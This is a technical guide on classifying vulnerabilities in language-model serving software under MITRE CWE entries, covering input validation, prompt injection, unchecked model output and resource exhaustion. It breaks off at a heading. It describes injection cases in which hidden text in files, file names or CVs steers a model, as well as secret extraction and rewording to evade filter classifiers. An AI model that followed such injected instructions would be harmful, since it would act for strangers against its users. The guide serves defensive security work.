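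The number of completions sets how many alternative replies the server produces. MITRE's CWE-1284 covers failures to validate numbers like this, which code uses to reserve memory, make calculations or control a loop. Developers often check only the upper limit. In one of MITRE's examples, a program rejects a game board's height or width if it is over 100, but accepts negative numbers. Two large negative numbers multiply to a large positive one, so the program tries to reserve an enormous amount of memory. In another example, a program accepts zero as the length of a list, then fails when it tries to fill the first place. A server that reserves space for each reply can make either mistake. If the number controls a loop, CWE-606, which covers unchecked loop conditions, is even more specific.

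CWE-1284 applies when an output cap is invalid by itself, for instance because it is negative. The cap of 50,000 tokens in the table may be valid for a short prompt, but it is too large for a prompt of 120,000 tokens in a window of 128,000. The server has to compare the cap with the prompt's length to catch this error, so CWE-1288 fits better.

Temperature needs a type check and then a range check, and the range check is easy to get wrong. Python's standard JSON reader accepts the special value NaN ("not a number"), and Python evaluates both "NaN is below 0" and "NaN is above 2" as false. Code that rejects temperatures below 0 or above 2 therefore lets NaN through, while code that accepts only temperatures from 0 to 2 rejects it. NaN passes the type check because Python treats it as a kind of number, so the failure is in the range check and maps to CWE-1284. If a temperature of 1.9 makes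 the model write nonsense, no check has failed, because the value is within the range. The entry to consider in that case is CWE-1434, which covers insecure settings.

A message in the message list may refer to an attached file by its position. MITRE's CWE-1285 covers using a position without checking that it exists. In MITRE's example, a program prints one of four items and reads memory beyond the list when the position is too high. Python stops with an error in that case, but it treats position −1 as the last item, so an unchecked request could return the wrong attachment without an error. The risk grows when the serving software passes the position to faster code written in another language, which may not check it. MITRE recommends particular care at such boundaries. For arrays, CWE-129 is the more specific entry.

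An image file's header gives the image's dimensions. At three bytes per pixel, an image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up 7.5 gigabytes once the server unpacks it, though the compressed file can be small. The server can also fail to validate the file in other ways. CWE-1287 fits if the server accepts a file labeled as an image without checking its contents, and CWE-1288 fits if it doesn't check that the size in the header matches the data.

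The response schema describes the structure the reply must have, such as fields for a total and a currency. The server translates it into rules that limit which tokens the decoding loop may pick. Many servers use a validation library to check the type of every request field, but they declare the schema field as "any object" because the caller decides its contents. The library then checks nothing inside it. A missing bracket or a broken search pattern therefore reaches the translation code, which raises an error. If nothing catches the error, the server process may stop and interrupt every other caller's request.

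That failure could fall under CWE-1286, for the missing syntax check, or CWE-248 (Uncaught Exception), for the missing error handling. The patch helps to choose between them. CWE-1286 fits better if the developers added a check when the request arrives, but CWE-248 is closer if they only caught the error, because the translation code had already detected the bad syntax. According to MITRE's advice on fuzzing (sending a program large numbers of malformed inputs), an error message from the interpreter is a sign that the application did not detect and handle the input itself, which suggests a validation failure.

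Developers sometimes put all these checks in the client library they give to customers. An attacker can skip them by writing a different client. CWE-602 covers this reliance on the client.

A crash alone does not justify any of these entries. The automated search of vLLM and SGLang described earlier used only valid requests, so checking the fields would not have prevented the faults it found. Those faults would need entries on memory handling or isolation.

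### Malformed values in published vulnerabilities

One of MITRE's examples for CWE-20 is a flaw in Ollama, a tool that downloads language models and runs them on a user's own computer. GCVE's *Improper Input Validation*, a copy of the version 4.20 record, identifies the flaw as CVE-2024-37032, also known as Probllama. Ollama fetches models from a registry, a server that lists each model's files and gives a digest for each file. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, here a fixed number of letters and digits. Ollama did not check the digest's format before using it to build a file path, so a hostile registry could send `../` sequences instead of a digest and reach files outside the intended folder.

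MITRE maps the case as CWE-1287, which leads to CWE-23, relative path traversal. A validation entry is reasonable because a real digest never contains dots or slashes, so a format check would have fixed the flaw completely. The choice of CWE-1287, which covers type, over CWE-1286, which covers syntax, is less clear. "Format" could as easily mean syntax as type, so choosing CWE-1286 would not be far wrong. The input that needs validation also includes more than the fields of a request. Here the caller may only have asked for a model, and the bad value came from the registry's server.

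The image field has a close parallel in a Python library that processed images without limiting how many bands, or colour layers, a file could specify. MITRE describes this flaw (CWE-1284) as leading to excessive memory use (CWE-789) or to an integer overflow (CWE-190), where a number becomes too large for the space that holds it. A server that used such a library to process images would have the same flaw. Older examples on the CWE-20 page include crashes caused by a missing parameter, an empty attachment and a web request without a version number.

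### Why free text has no equivalent check

All the checks in the table compare a value with a rule the developer can state in advance. MITRE recommends an "accept known good" approach, accepting only input that strictly conforms to a specification. No such specification exists for the text of a prompt, because the assistant has to accept questions in any wording and price lists from new suppliers.

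Whether a prompt is safe depends on its wording, its source, the model that receives it, the earlier conversation and the tools the model can use. "Ignore column C and use column D" is a reasonable request from the user, but in a supplier's file it may be an attempt to change the total. A prompt that is harmless with one model can also cause trouble with the model that replaces it.

Random sampling during decoding adds another difficulty. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts on average. A developer who tried it 100 times before accepting it would see no harmful reply about 90% of the time. If users then sent the prompt 10,000 times, about ten replies would be harmful. File paths don't have this problem because a path is either inside the permitted folder or outside it.

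MITRE acknowledges that validation is not always sufficient when a product must support free-form text. It usually recommends escaping such text, as with the apostrophe in "O'Reilly". Escaping works for a database because a database has exact rules for what counts as a command. A language model has no equivalent rules, which makes prompt injection (CWE-1427) hard to prevent. If a report maps "the model followed a harmful prompt" to CWE-20 and nobody can state what check was missing, the mapping is probably wrong.

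A server can measure the length of an input exactly, but developers often limit the number of characters, while the model's capacity depends on tokens. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a limit of 400,000 characters usually allows about 100,000 tokens of English. Some tokenizers split rare characters into individual bytes, up to four per character, so the same limit could allow up to 1.6 million tokens. The chat template also adds the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions after the server has measured the user's text.

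The sound way to check prompt length is to count tokens after the application has assembled the whole prompt. This follows MITRE's general advice to validate data after combining it from several sources. A missing length check is harder to classify. CWE-1284 covers quantities that the input specifies, but a prompt does not specify its token count, so the server has to calculate it. MITRE's list of properties includes such derived quantities, but none of the entries directly below CWE-20 is specifically about them. If an overlong prompt uses up memory or processor time, an entry on missing resource limits will usually describe the mistake better. If the developers measured the right thing too soon, CWE-179, which covers validation that happens too early, may apply.

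### Classifiers as validators

Since nobody can write a rule that identifies safe prompts, many developers train a classifier to estimate how likely a prompt is to be hostile and refuse prompts that score above a threshold. This check is validation in CWE's narrow sense because it accepts or refuses the text without changing it. Unlike a range check, though, it makes mistakes even when it works as intended.

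Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. If its classifier catches 95% of the hostile prompts and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it misses 50 hostile prompts a day and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless prompts.

Attackers also choose which prompts to send, and a miss rate that would be tolerable for accidents can be far too high against someone who is free to keep trying. If each reworded attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal and a service can suspend an account after several of them.

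Whether a classifier's failure to catch a single prompt is a weakness depends on how one reads CWE-20. The definition includes input that a product "incorrectly validates", so on a literal reading every missed prompt qualifies. Every product that uses a classifier would then have a vulnerability that no patch could fix, and the CWE number would be useless to developers, who already know that the classifier is imperfect.

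It is more useful to look for a decision that the developers could have made differently. If the classifier checks only the first 500 tokens of a long prompt, an attacker can put the hostile part after them, and this gap is an ordinary validation mistake. If the product lets text through whenever the classifier times out, CWE-636 (Not Failing Securely) fits well. If the filter is a list of forbidden words that omits an obvious one, the entry is CWE-184 (Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs), and a developer can fix the list by adding the word.

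The design around the classifier may also be at fault. Developers who let a model delete files, with only a classifier to stop hostile requests, have accepted that some of those requests will succeed. CWE-862 may then be the better entry if the product never checks whether the user is allowed to delete the file, or CWE-250 if the tool runs with more privileges than it needs. If none of this applies and the classifier misses about as many prompts as its developers measured, the miss is an expected error. It belongs in the bug tracker as an example for the next round of training, without a CWE number.

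### How far CWE-1039 reaches

CWE-1039 looks like the natural entry for a fooled classifier. In April 2026, before version 5.0 reworded the entry, MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of AI weaknesses defined it as covering products that use an automated mechanism, such as machine learning, to recognize complex input as a particular concept or category. Such a product has the weakness if it fails to detect or handle input that someone has modified or constructed so that the mechanism recognizes the wrong concept. MITRE gives images and audio as examples of complex input.

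The April definition does not exclude text. A prompt filter recognizes text as hostile or harmless, and an attacker who adds odd spacing or misspellings so that the filter labels a hostile prompt harmless is doing what the definition describes. The entry also applies to a language model used to separate spam from ordinary email. It does not apply to a filter that misclassifies an unaltered message, because the definition requires input that someone modified or constructed to cause the error.

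CWE-1039 covers only recognition, so it fits much less well when a model writes replies. Suppose a user wraps a forbidden question in a story and a chatbot answers it. CWE-1039 could apply if the chatbot failed to recognize the question as forbidden. But the same model might label the question correctly if a developer asked it to, and still answer it inside the story. The failure would then be in what the model produced. Similarly, a model may correctly identify a sentence hidden in a price list as an instruction and then follow it, even though it came from a supplier with no authority to give instructions.

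## Mapping injected instructions and unchecked output

When a model follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's price list, the usual candidate is CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting ("LLM" stands for large language model), rather than CWE-1039. CWE-1427 describes how the attacker's text got into the prompt. But the fix is often in the code that acts on the model's reply, and then an older entry may describe the mistake better.

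### What CWE-1427 covers

MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that means the model fails to distinguish user input from developer instructions. It is a base-level entry, and its mapping label was "allowed" as of version 4.20.

In one of MITRE's examples, a program takes two CWE numbers from the user and inserts them into a prompt that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between the two entries. A user can add another request after the second number, and the chatbot carries out both requests. MITRE fixes this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because CWE numbers have a fixed format, but most prompts have to include free text.

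In another example, a developer puts a secret token in the system prompt of an agent that tells jokes, and the agent reveals the token when a user asks. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, then offers the better fix of keeping secrets out of the prompt. The corrected prompt on the page does both, so the example does not show that a refusal instruction can protect a secret.

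The joke agent is a doubtful case of CWE-1427. The program already passes the developer's text and the user's text as separate messages, and the avoidable mistake was giving the model a secret. In its mapping notes, MITRE advises that a different entry might be needed when the main concern is that sensitive information was inserted inadvertently.

The notes give the same advice for two other situations. One is jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore restrictions its publisher trained into it. The user is entitled to give the model instructions, so the way the developer built the prompt is usually not at fault. The other is building prompts from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. This can happen in indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no access to the system plants text in a document or web page that the system later reads.

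This last piece of advice is hard to apply. Elsewhere in the entry, MITRE warns that outside sources such as Wikipedia may be malicious, which suggests that it does cover indirect attacks. MITRE also doesn't name the alternative. CWE-501, which covers mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure, seems close, but it would apply to almost every product that shows a model a document. One workable reading keeps CWE-1427 as a candidate when the product had to read the text, as with the price list. If the assistant also unnecessarily opened every web page the price list linked to, the mistake was reading those pages.

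### Bound parameters and prompts

In a database query, neutralization can be complete. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant looks up a supplier's email address. A careless program joins the supplier's name to the text of the query, so an apostrophe in the name can change what the query does. A safer program uses a bound parameter:

`SELECT email FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The database parses this text into operations: search the table of suppliers, compare each name with one value, and return the matching email address. The question mark holds the place of the value, which the program supplies separately. No name supplied this way can add an operation, whatever characters it contains, because the database doesn't read it as part of the command. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the code, without testing any names.

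Even in SQL, a parameter can stand for a value but not for a table name or a sort order, so a program that lets callers choose either one must check their choice against a list of permitted options.

A chat template looks similar because it puts markers between the developer's text and everyone else's. Attackers can get around it in two ways, only one of which has a complete fix.

The first is to forge a marker. If the tokenizer converts a marker in user input into the same special token that the template produces, an uploaded file can appear to contain a new developer message. The application can prevent this by making the tokenizer treat all outside text as ordinary characters. A product that doesn't do this is a clear case of CWE-1427, because MITRE mentions special characters and tags as a way to override a developer's instructions.

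The second is to write an instruction in plain English, which needs no marker. A database determines the structure of a query before it uses the value. A model has no such stage and computes the next token from the whole sequence, including the markers. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this the central point of his December 2025 NCSC post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions because "there is only ever 'next token'".

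Developers can still make an attack less likely to succeed by marking outside text as data, training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, or trying to detect hostile text. David C accepts that marking helps, but warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. MITRE rates the effectiveness of careful prompt construction as moderate and that of removing misleading or dangerous characters as "high". The high rating is reasonable for forged markers but seems too optimistic for instructions in plain language, which need no unusual characters.

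The difference also affects how developers check a repair. MITRE recommends running each test several times, because the model's replies vary, and testing again whenever the model or its weights change. A bound parameter does not need retesting when someone enters a new supplier.

### The parent entry, command injection

CWE-1427 is a child of CWE-77, command injection. MITRE's *CWE-77* defines command injection as building a command from outside input without neutralizing the parts that could change the command. The entry also uses the program that compares CWE entries as an example, because the prompt "effectively acts as a command to the chatbot component". Placing CWE-1427 under CWE-77 makes sense if a prompt counts as a command in a language without fixed grammar.

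CWE-77 is a class labeled "allowed with review", mainly because mappers often choose it when they mean CWE-78, which covers operating system commands. If a product inserts a model's reply into a system command, CWE-78 is the closer match. If the injected text only changes what the model does, CWE-1427 is closer.

Older advice can lead a mapper to CWE-77 instead of CWE-1427. MITRE added a prompt injection example to CWE-77 in version 4.15, in July 2024, four months before CWE-1427 existed. The mapping notes for CWE-1426 from the same release recommended CWE-77 for most prompt injection, and that advice was still there in version 4.20. MITRE lists CVE-2024-5184, a flaw in an email analysis product, as an example for both CWE-77 and CWE-1427. Using CWE-77 for prompt injection in a mid-2024 record was therefore consistent with the best advice at the time, but a mapper today can choose the narrower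 CWE-1427.

MITRE also distinguishes injection from features that deliberately let someone supply a whole command. In those features, the underlying mistake may be missing or incorrect authorization, since only some people should be able to run commands. Many coding agents have a feature of this kind, a tool that runs any command the model writes. CWE-78 describes such a tool poorly because the model writes the whole command instead of inserting something into one the developer composed. It is more useful to ask who is allowed to cause the tool to run, and with what permissions.

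### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

MITRE gives less weight to the separation of instructions from data than many in the AI community do, whereas David C considers it crucial. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it may lead developers to expect a fix as complete as bound parameters. He thinks there is a good chance that no such fix will ever exist for prompt injection.

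These positions conflict less than they appear to, because MITRE is concerned with how to describe a mistake and David C with whether developers can remove it. A catalogue can include a mistake that has only partial remedies. But a base-level entry should suggest how to prevent the weakness, and for instructions in plain language, CWE-1427 can offer only ways to make attacks less likely. Developers who read "CWE-89" in a report know to use bound parameters, but they get no comparable direction from "CWE-1427".

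David C's argument is strong for current models, and he limits it to them. It is based on how they compute text, so better training alone would not invalidate it. A future design that processed instructions and data separately might, and he says only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The possibility of such a design does not affect how someone should map a flaw in a product on sale today.

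He instead proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, if an email assistant can read its owner's mailbox, a stranger may be able to get it to forward private mail by sending it a message. David C links the idea to CWE-441, but argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

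MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* gives a narrower definition. A product has this weakness, CWE-441, when it forwards a request to an actor outside its control without sufficiently preserving the request's original source, so the product appears to be the source. The email assistant can fit if it sends a stranger's request to an outside service under its owner's name. The spreadsheet assistant doesn't fit, because its calculator is part of the product. CWE-918, a child of CWE-441, is a more specific match when a server fetches an address that the model supplied.

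The usual fix for a confused deputy is to pass on the requester's identity so that the receiver can check the requester's permissions. This is difficult with a model because nobody can reliably tell which part of the context led to a tool call. Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, whose exchange David C cites, suggest a cautious substitute in which a model processing a party's text has no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarize it, but could use only the tools that the developer would let the stranger use directly.

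This rule does not depend on detecting hostile text, but it can conflict with what users want. Many people want an email assistant so that it can act on messages from strangers, for instance by adding a meeting to a calendar. David C's advice for such conflicts is that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### Unchecked output and the receiving component

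Once hostile text has influenced a reply, the damage depends on what the product does with that reply. CWE-1426 covers failures to validate a generative model's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy. It looks like the natural entry for a product that checks replies too little, although its mapping label was "discouraged" as of version 4.20.

GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* reproduces two reasons for caution about mapping to this entry. MITRE might still change it substantially, and mappers often misinterpret it. The AI Working Group wrote the entry in June and July 2024 and chose to publish it quickly and add to it later. MITRE advises analysts to check first whether a well-known weakness is the real cause. It suggests CWE-77 as one alternative, along with CWE-94 for output that goes straight into a component that runs code and CWE-116 for output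 that the product should have encoded or escaped.

MITRE also compares many prompt injection flaws to second-order SQL injection. In that attack, a program stores an attacker's text in a database without harm. Another part of the program later reads the text back and builds a query from it, treating it as safe because it came from the company's own database. The mistake is in the code that builds that query. A language model can take the database's place, passing text that an attacker influenced to code that trusts it.

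A mapper can therefore often choose an entry by looking at where the reply goes:

| What receives the model's output | What the developer omitted | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | Encoding, so that the browser shows the text and does not run it | CWE-79 |
| A database query | Bound parameters for values | CWE-89 |
| A code interpreter | A restriction to the intended kind of expression | CWE-94, or CWE-95 for `eval` |
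| A function that fetches web addresses | A list of permitted destinations | CWE-918 |
| A tool with more rights than its task needs | A less privileged account | CWE-250 |

CVE-2024-3402, a flaw in a graphical interface for ChatGPT, belongs in the first row. MITRE describes it as a chain in which CWE-1426 leads to cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The interface validated the user's input but not the model's output, so a reply could run code in the user's browser. Encoding the reply before displaying it would prevent this, however the attacker worded the prompt. Developers can find this fix under CWE-79, but only a general warning under CWE-1426.

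CWE-1426 is more useful when no program misinterprets the reply. Suppose a company's policy forbids its support chatbot from showing full card numbers, and the developers could easily have searched each reply for them but never did. A card number is harmless text to a browser, so encoding the reply would not help, but CWE-1426 describes the missing check well. Given the entry's label, a mapper who uses it should add a sentence identifying the policy and the missing check.

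A technically valid reply can also cause harm. If an agent can delete files, a request to delete the wrong file looks just like a request to delete the right one. CWE-250, which covers operations at a higher privilege level than necessary, may apply here. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name for it, a term that also appears in OWASP's list of risks.

The test for CWE-250 is whether the product can still do its job without the permission. The spreadsheet assistant can add up a column without permission to delete files, so the calculator had an unnecessary privilege. An assistant built to tidy folders needs that permission, so CWE-250 would be wrong. If that assistant never checked whether the user was allowed to delete the file, CWE-862 fits. If the user was allowed to delete it but a stranger's text caused the deletion, CWE-1427 may be the closest remaining entry.

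### How issuers classified similar cases

Issuers have not settled on one approach in published records. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces two cases that MITRE describes as chains from CWE-1427 to an older weakness. In CVE-2023-32786, an attacker used prompt injection to make a framework fetch data from any address (CWE-918). In CVE-2024-5565, prompt injection caused a library that charts database results to run arbitrary Python code (CWE-94).

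Vendors and security companies usually give less detail. The next table shows six of their records as GCVE reproduces them.

| Product | Untrusted source | Action reached | CWE | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Not described | Taking the contents of a private issue | CWE-1427 | Upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2 |
| Windsurf, CVE-2025-36730 | A file name | Following instructions in the name | CWE-1427 | Not described |
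| Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder, CVE-2025-10875 | Not described | Code injection | CWE-1427 | Version 1.11.6 |
| Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder, CVE-2025-64318 | Not described | Changing configuration files | CWE-1427 | Version 1.12.1 |
| Agentforce Vibes Extension, CVE-2025-64320 | Not described | Code injection | CWE-1427 | Version 3.2.0 |
| Mattermost, CVE-2025-31363 | An authenticated user's injected prompt | Taking data from servers the victim can reach | CWE-1426 | Versions later than 9.11.9, 10.4.2 and 10.5.0 |

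Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, is the clearest match for CWE-1427. The security company Tenable, which issued the record, explains that the editor appends a file's name to the user's prompt and then follows instructions in that name. The fault is in how the product builds a prompt, as the definition requires. The editor was in "Write mode" at the time, so requiring the user's approval for more actions might also have limited the harm.

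GitLab's mapping to CWE-1427 is plausible but harder to judge. GitLab hosts software projects. According to the record, an attacker with an account could use prompt injection to take the contents of a private issue (a bug report or task), but only if another user took some action. The flaw could have been in how GitLab built the prompt, in which issues its assistant could read, or in where the assistant could send text. Each would need a different repair, but the only solution in the record is to upgrade. GitLab restricts access to the linked bug reports, so most outsiders can't find out which part changed or confirm the mapping.

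The three records from Salesforce, which makes the Mulesoft and Agentforce products, have a similar problem. Two of them combine CWE-1427 with the phrase "allows Code Injection", which Salesforce takes from a catalogue of attack patterns. If the products ran code that they should only have displayed, CWE-94 would be more useful to other developers. If they were supposed to run code, the fault may be missing approval or excessive privileges.

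Mattermost, a workplace chat program, gives a more helpful description of a flaw but a less helpful CWE number, CWE-1426. The flaw is in its AI plugin, which can look up tasks in Jira, a project tracker. Mattermost states that the product failed to restrict the domains that the model could ask it to contact. This closely matches CWE-918, because the server accepted an address without ensuring that it was the expected destination. The repair is a list of permitted domains, which would work even if every prompt injection succeeded. Mattermost could defend CWE-1426 because the product failed to validate an address in the model's output, but CWE-918 identifies the missing check, and MITRE does not discourage its use.

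GCVE also lists CVE-2025-62453 under CWE-1426. This flaw allowed an attacker to bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. The record gives the cause as "improper validation of generative AI output", which is almost exactly the title of CWE-1426. Because a description like this adds nothing to the CWE number, a mapper should check other sources to find out which check was missing.

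The disagreement comes partly from the catalogue. In July 2024 MITRE published CWE-1426 and recommended CWE-77 for most prompt injection, and it left that advice in place when it added CWE-1427 in November. The disagreement also arises because the records focus on the attack. The words "prompt injection" can make CWE-1427 seem the obvious choice before anyone has looked at the fix.

### Choosing the entry by the repair

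A better method is to ask which change would have made the hostile text harmless, however the attacker worded it. The Mattermost flaw needed a list of permitted domains. The spreadsheet assistant needed a calculator that accepts only arithmetic, so CWE-95 fits. CWE-1427 is right if the change is in how the application assembles the prompt, as with forged markers. The change is often needed elsewhere, though, since most of the flaws Ma and colleagues found that required a model were injection into programs, queries or commands.

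If issuers use this method to file every case under code injection or request forgery, people who count CWE numbers may underestimate how often models follow a stranger's instructions. A chain such as MITRE's "1427, then 918" records both the prompt injection and the request forgery. When a record has room for only one number, the entry that leads to a reliable repair is usually more useful to developers, and the description can still mention prompt injection.

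Sometimes no such repair exists. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The output is an ordinary score, so there is nothing to encode. The system must read the CV and produce a score, so it has no unnecessary permissions to remove. The developers can mark the CV as data, compare scores with and without any invisible text, or have a person review the results, but none of these measures stops every attack. CWE-1427 is the best available entry for this case, and the mapper should note that these measures reduce the risk without removing it.

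## Choosing an entry for resource exhaustion in serving code

When a language model server runs out of memory or stops responding, the fix is usually clearer than it is for prompt injection. Developers can add a limit, free memory sooner or replace a slow algorithm. CWE has separate entries for the mistakes behind these failures, but mappers often choose CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption, because its name matches the outage.

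### The definition and mapping notes of CWE-400

MITRE's *CWE-400* covers products that do not properly control how they allocate and maintain a limited resource, such as memory, disk space, processor time or database connections. A language model server also has limited request slots and limited memory for each token's intermediate results.

Resource exhaustion usually causes an outage, but MITRE warns that it can also make a product "fail open", meaning that the product stops enforcing its security checks. An attacker could exploit this by overloading a classifier that lets prompts through when it times out.

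MITRE discourages using the entry for three reasons. It is meant for products that should track and restrict their own consumption, but mappers confuse it with the impact of any vulnerability that uses up resources. They also choose it for reports with little information, and it is very abstract, only one level below a pillar. The entry's earlier title may have added to the confusion. Until October 2008 it was "Resource Exhaustion", which names an impact, and MITRE still lists that phrase as an alternative name.

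A record from July 2026 shows how little a mapping to CWE-400 can convey. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the record for CVE-2026-47476, a flaw in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs models for many callers at once. According to the description, an attacker can cause uncontrolled resource consumption, which might lead to denial of service. This repeats the title of CWE-400 and adds the impact, and the list of affected versions is empty. A developer can't tell which resource ran out or which operation used it, so a better mapping would have to start from NVIDIA's patch.

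Other mappings to CWE-400 are wrong. GCVE's *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* lists 6,538 vulnerabilities under the entry, including a September 2026 flaw in the WordPress plugin Seraphinite Accelerator. In versions before 2.29.24, any logged-in user could save a malformed value that made every administration page fail, but this did not exhaust any resource. The plugin never checked whether the user was allowed to change the value, so CWE-862 fits, and CWE-248 describes the uncaught error that followed. The mapper probably chose CWE-400 because the report ends with "denial of service".

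MITRE tells mappers to find the specific mistake that causes the resource consumption, and suggests CWE-770, 771, 772, 410, 834 and 405. In version 5.0, MITRE reworded the descriptions of CWE-405, 410, 771 and 834 and revised the mapping notes of CWE-410. It did not change the description or mapping notes of CWE-400.

### Five questions about the mistake

The six suggestions can be turned into five questions, which a mapper can ask in this order:

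| Question | Entry if the answer is yes | More specific entries |
|---|---|---|
| Could a caller take an unlimited amount of something the server allocates? | CWE-770 | CWE-789, for memory whose size depends on an outside number |
| Did the server keep something it no longer needed? | CWE-772, or CWE-771 if the program lost track of it | CWE-401 for memory, CWE-775 for open files |
| Was a shared pool too small for the demand it had to meet? | CWE-410 | |
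| Did a loop or function repeat too many times? | CWE-834 | CWE-674 for recursion, CWE-835 for a loop that cannot end |
| Did a small input cause disproportionate work? | CWE-405 | CWE-1333 for regular expressions, CWE-407 for other slow algorithms |

The questions start with allocations, which are fairly easy to measure, and end with running time, which takes more analysis. Some kind of limit would reduce the damage in almost every case of exhaustion, so a mapper who accepts any missing limit as a "yes" will almost always stop at CWE-770. The mapper should stop there only if a limit would correct the mistake, and should go on to the other questions if it would merely hide a leak or a slow algorithm.

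### Was a limit missing?

MITRE's *CWE-770* covers products that allocate a reusable resource for someone "without imposing any intended restrictions" on its size or number. It is a base-level entry, and MITRE allows mappers to use it. MITRE also classes it as a primary weakness, meaning it can exist without a preceding weakness.

In one of MITRE's examples for CWE-400, a program reads an entire web request into memory, whatever its length. The corrected version stops after a million bytes. The spreadsheet assistant's server would have the same weakness if it read uploaded price lists without a size limit. To fill ten gigabytes of memory, an attacker would have to send about ten gigabytes of data. Memory use grows in proportion to the input, so the algorithm is sound and only the limit is missing.

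CWE-789 is a narrower entry for a product that allocates memory based on a number from outside without checking that the number is reasonable. MITRE mentions a web application firewall, a filter in front of a website, that used too much memory when a request declared a large body but didn't include one. In such cases, CWE-1284, on unchecked quantities, covers the missing check, while CWE-789 covers the allocation that follows.

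A server that logs every prompt in full can also run out of disk space. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes of English text, so a million of them take up about 400 gigabytes. CWE-779 (Logging of Excessive Data) is more specific to this mistake than CWE-770.

A server that accepts at most 100 requests at a time may still let a single customer send all 100, so MITRE recommends limits for each user. The server must also enforce the limit itself. MITRE describes a ticket website whose menu offered up to ten tickets, but whose server accepted any number.

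Two common defences against floods of requests may still leave a product open to outages, so a successful flood is not by itself proof of CWE-770. If a server suspends accounts that send too many requests, an attacker who can impersonate a customer can get that customer locked out. If it slows down everyone equally, the attack still works but takes more resources.

### Was something never released?

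A server can allocate a sensible amount of a resource to each request and still run out if it doesn't release the resource afterward. CWE-772 covers failure to release a resource after its useful life. CWE-771 covers a program that can no longer release a resource because it has lost its reference to it, such as a memory block's number.

MITRE says these mistakes often come from error handling and from confusion over which part of a program should release a resource. Language model servers are prone to both. Suppose a user closes the browser while the spreadsheet assistant is writing a reply. The API server detects the lost connection, but the scheduler holds the memory for the request's intermediate results. If each component is written to rely on the other to release that memory, every abandoned request ties up some of it until someone restarts the server.

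To check for the leak, a tester can send 1,000 requests, cancel them halfway, wait for the server to become idle, measure its memory use, and repeat this several times. If idle memory use rises by a similar amount each round, the server is probably failing to release some memory. A cache also raises idle memory use at first because it keeps results for reuse, but a cache with a working size limit eventually stops growing.

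Leaks also cause some crashes that testers can't reproduce. According to MITRE, fuzzing a product without restarting it may reveal a crash that occurs only sometimes with the same input. The last input before the crash may be harmless, and earlier ones may have used up the memory.

In one of MITRE's examples, an antivirus program encountered a malformed file and returned from a function without closing it. The program eventually ran out of file handles, the references a program needs to use open files, and its scans failed. MITRE records this as a chain from the leak (CWE-775) to its result (CWE-400). If a record has room for only one number, CWE-775 would be much more informative to a developer than CWE-400.

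### Was the pool too small?

CWE-410 applies when a shared resource pool is too small for peak demand, so that a fairly large number of requests can prevent other people from using it. Suppose a server has eight request slots and each reply takes 30 seconds. It can complete 16 requests a minute. If 20 arrive each minute, the queue grows by four a minute, and after an hour a new request waits about 15 minutes.

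The classification depends on who sends the requests and how many the operator expected. If one customer is responsible for most of the 20, the missing per-user limit (CWE-770) is the better choice, because that customer could fill a larger pool too. If the requests come from many ordinary users and the operator expected that many, CWE-410 fits. A product that became more popular than its operator had planned for has a capacity problem, but not necessarily a security weakness.

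Fixing one of these weaknesses can introduce the other. MITRE warns developers who set limits to fix CWE-770 to avoid creating CWE-410. For example, a developer who reduces the slots from eight to two to protect the server's memory makes it easier for an attacker to occupy them all.

The configuration can also be the cause. MITRE notes that an operator might run a product with lower limits than its developers expected. The vulnerability is then in that installation, and a patch to the code might not help.

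### Did a loop run too long?

CWE-834 covers loops that a product runs without sufficiently limiting the number of iterations. The caller may control that number directly, as with the number of completions in a request, or indirectly through the data. If the exit condition can never be met, CWE-835 is more specific. The decoding loop needs separate treatment because the model's output partly determines when the loop stops.

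CWE-674 covers uncontrolled recursion, in which a function calls itself too many times. Each call takes up space on the stack, an area of memory that is usually small. One of MITRE's examples for CWE-400 is a mail server that failed on deeply nested messages. The response schema in an API request can also be deeply nested, because a field may contain an object with its own fields, and a schema with 10,000 levels is easy to write.

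The result depends on the language. By default, Python raises an error after roughly 1,000 nested calls, so a server that catches the error loses only the request that caused it. C code usually has no such safeguard, and running out of stack can crash the whole process. Serving software often combines the two languages, so a mapper should find out which one processes the schema before judging severity. CWE-674 applies in both cases if nothing limits the depth.

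Web loaders, which fetch pages for a model to read, can also recurse without end. Suppose a loader calls itself to follow every link, and page A links to page B, which links back to A. The loader fetches the two pages alternately until it runs out of stack or someone stops it. A maximum depth would end the recursion, but keeping a list of visited pages is a better fix because it also avoids the wasted requests. Checking the caller's request would not reveal the problem because the page's author controls the links.

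### Did a small input cause disproportionate work?

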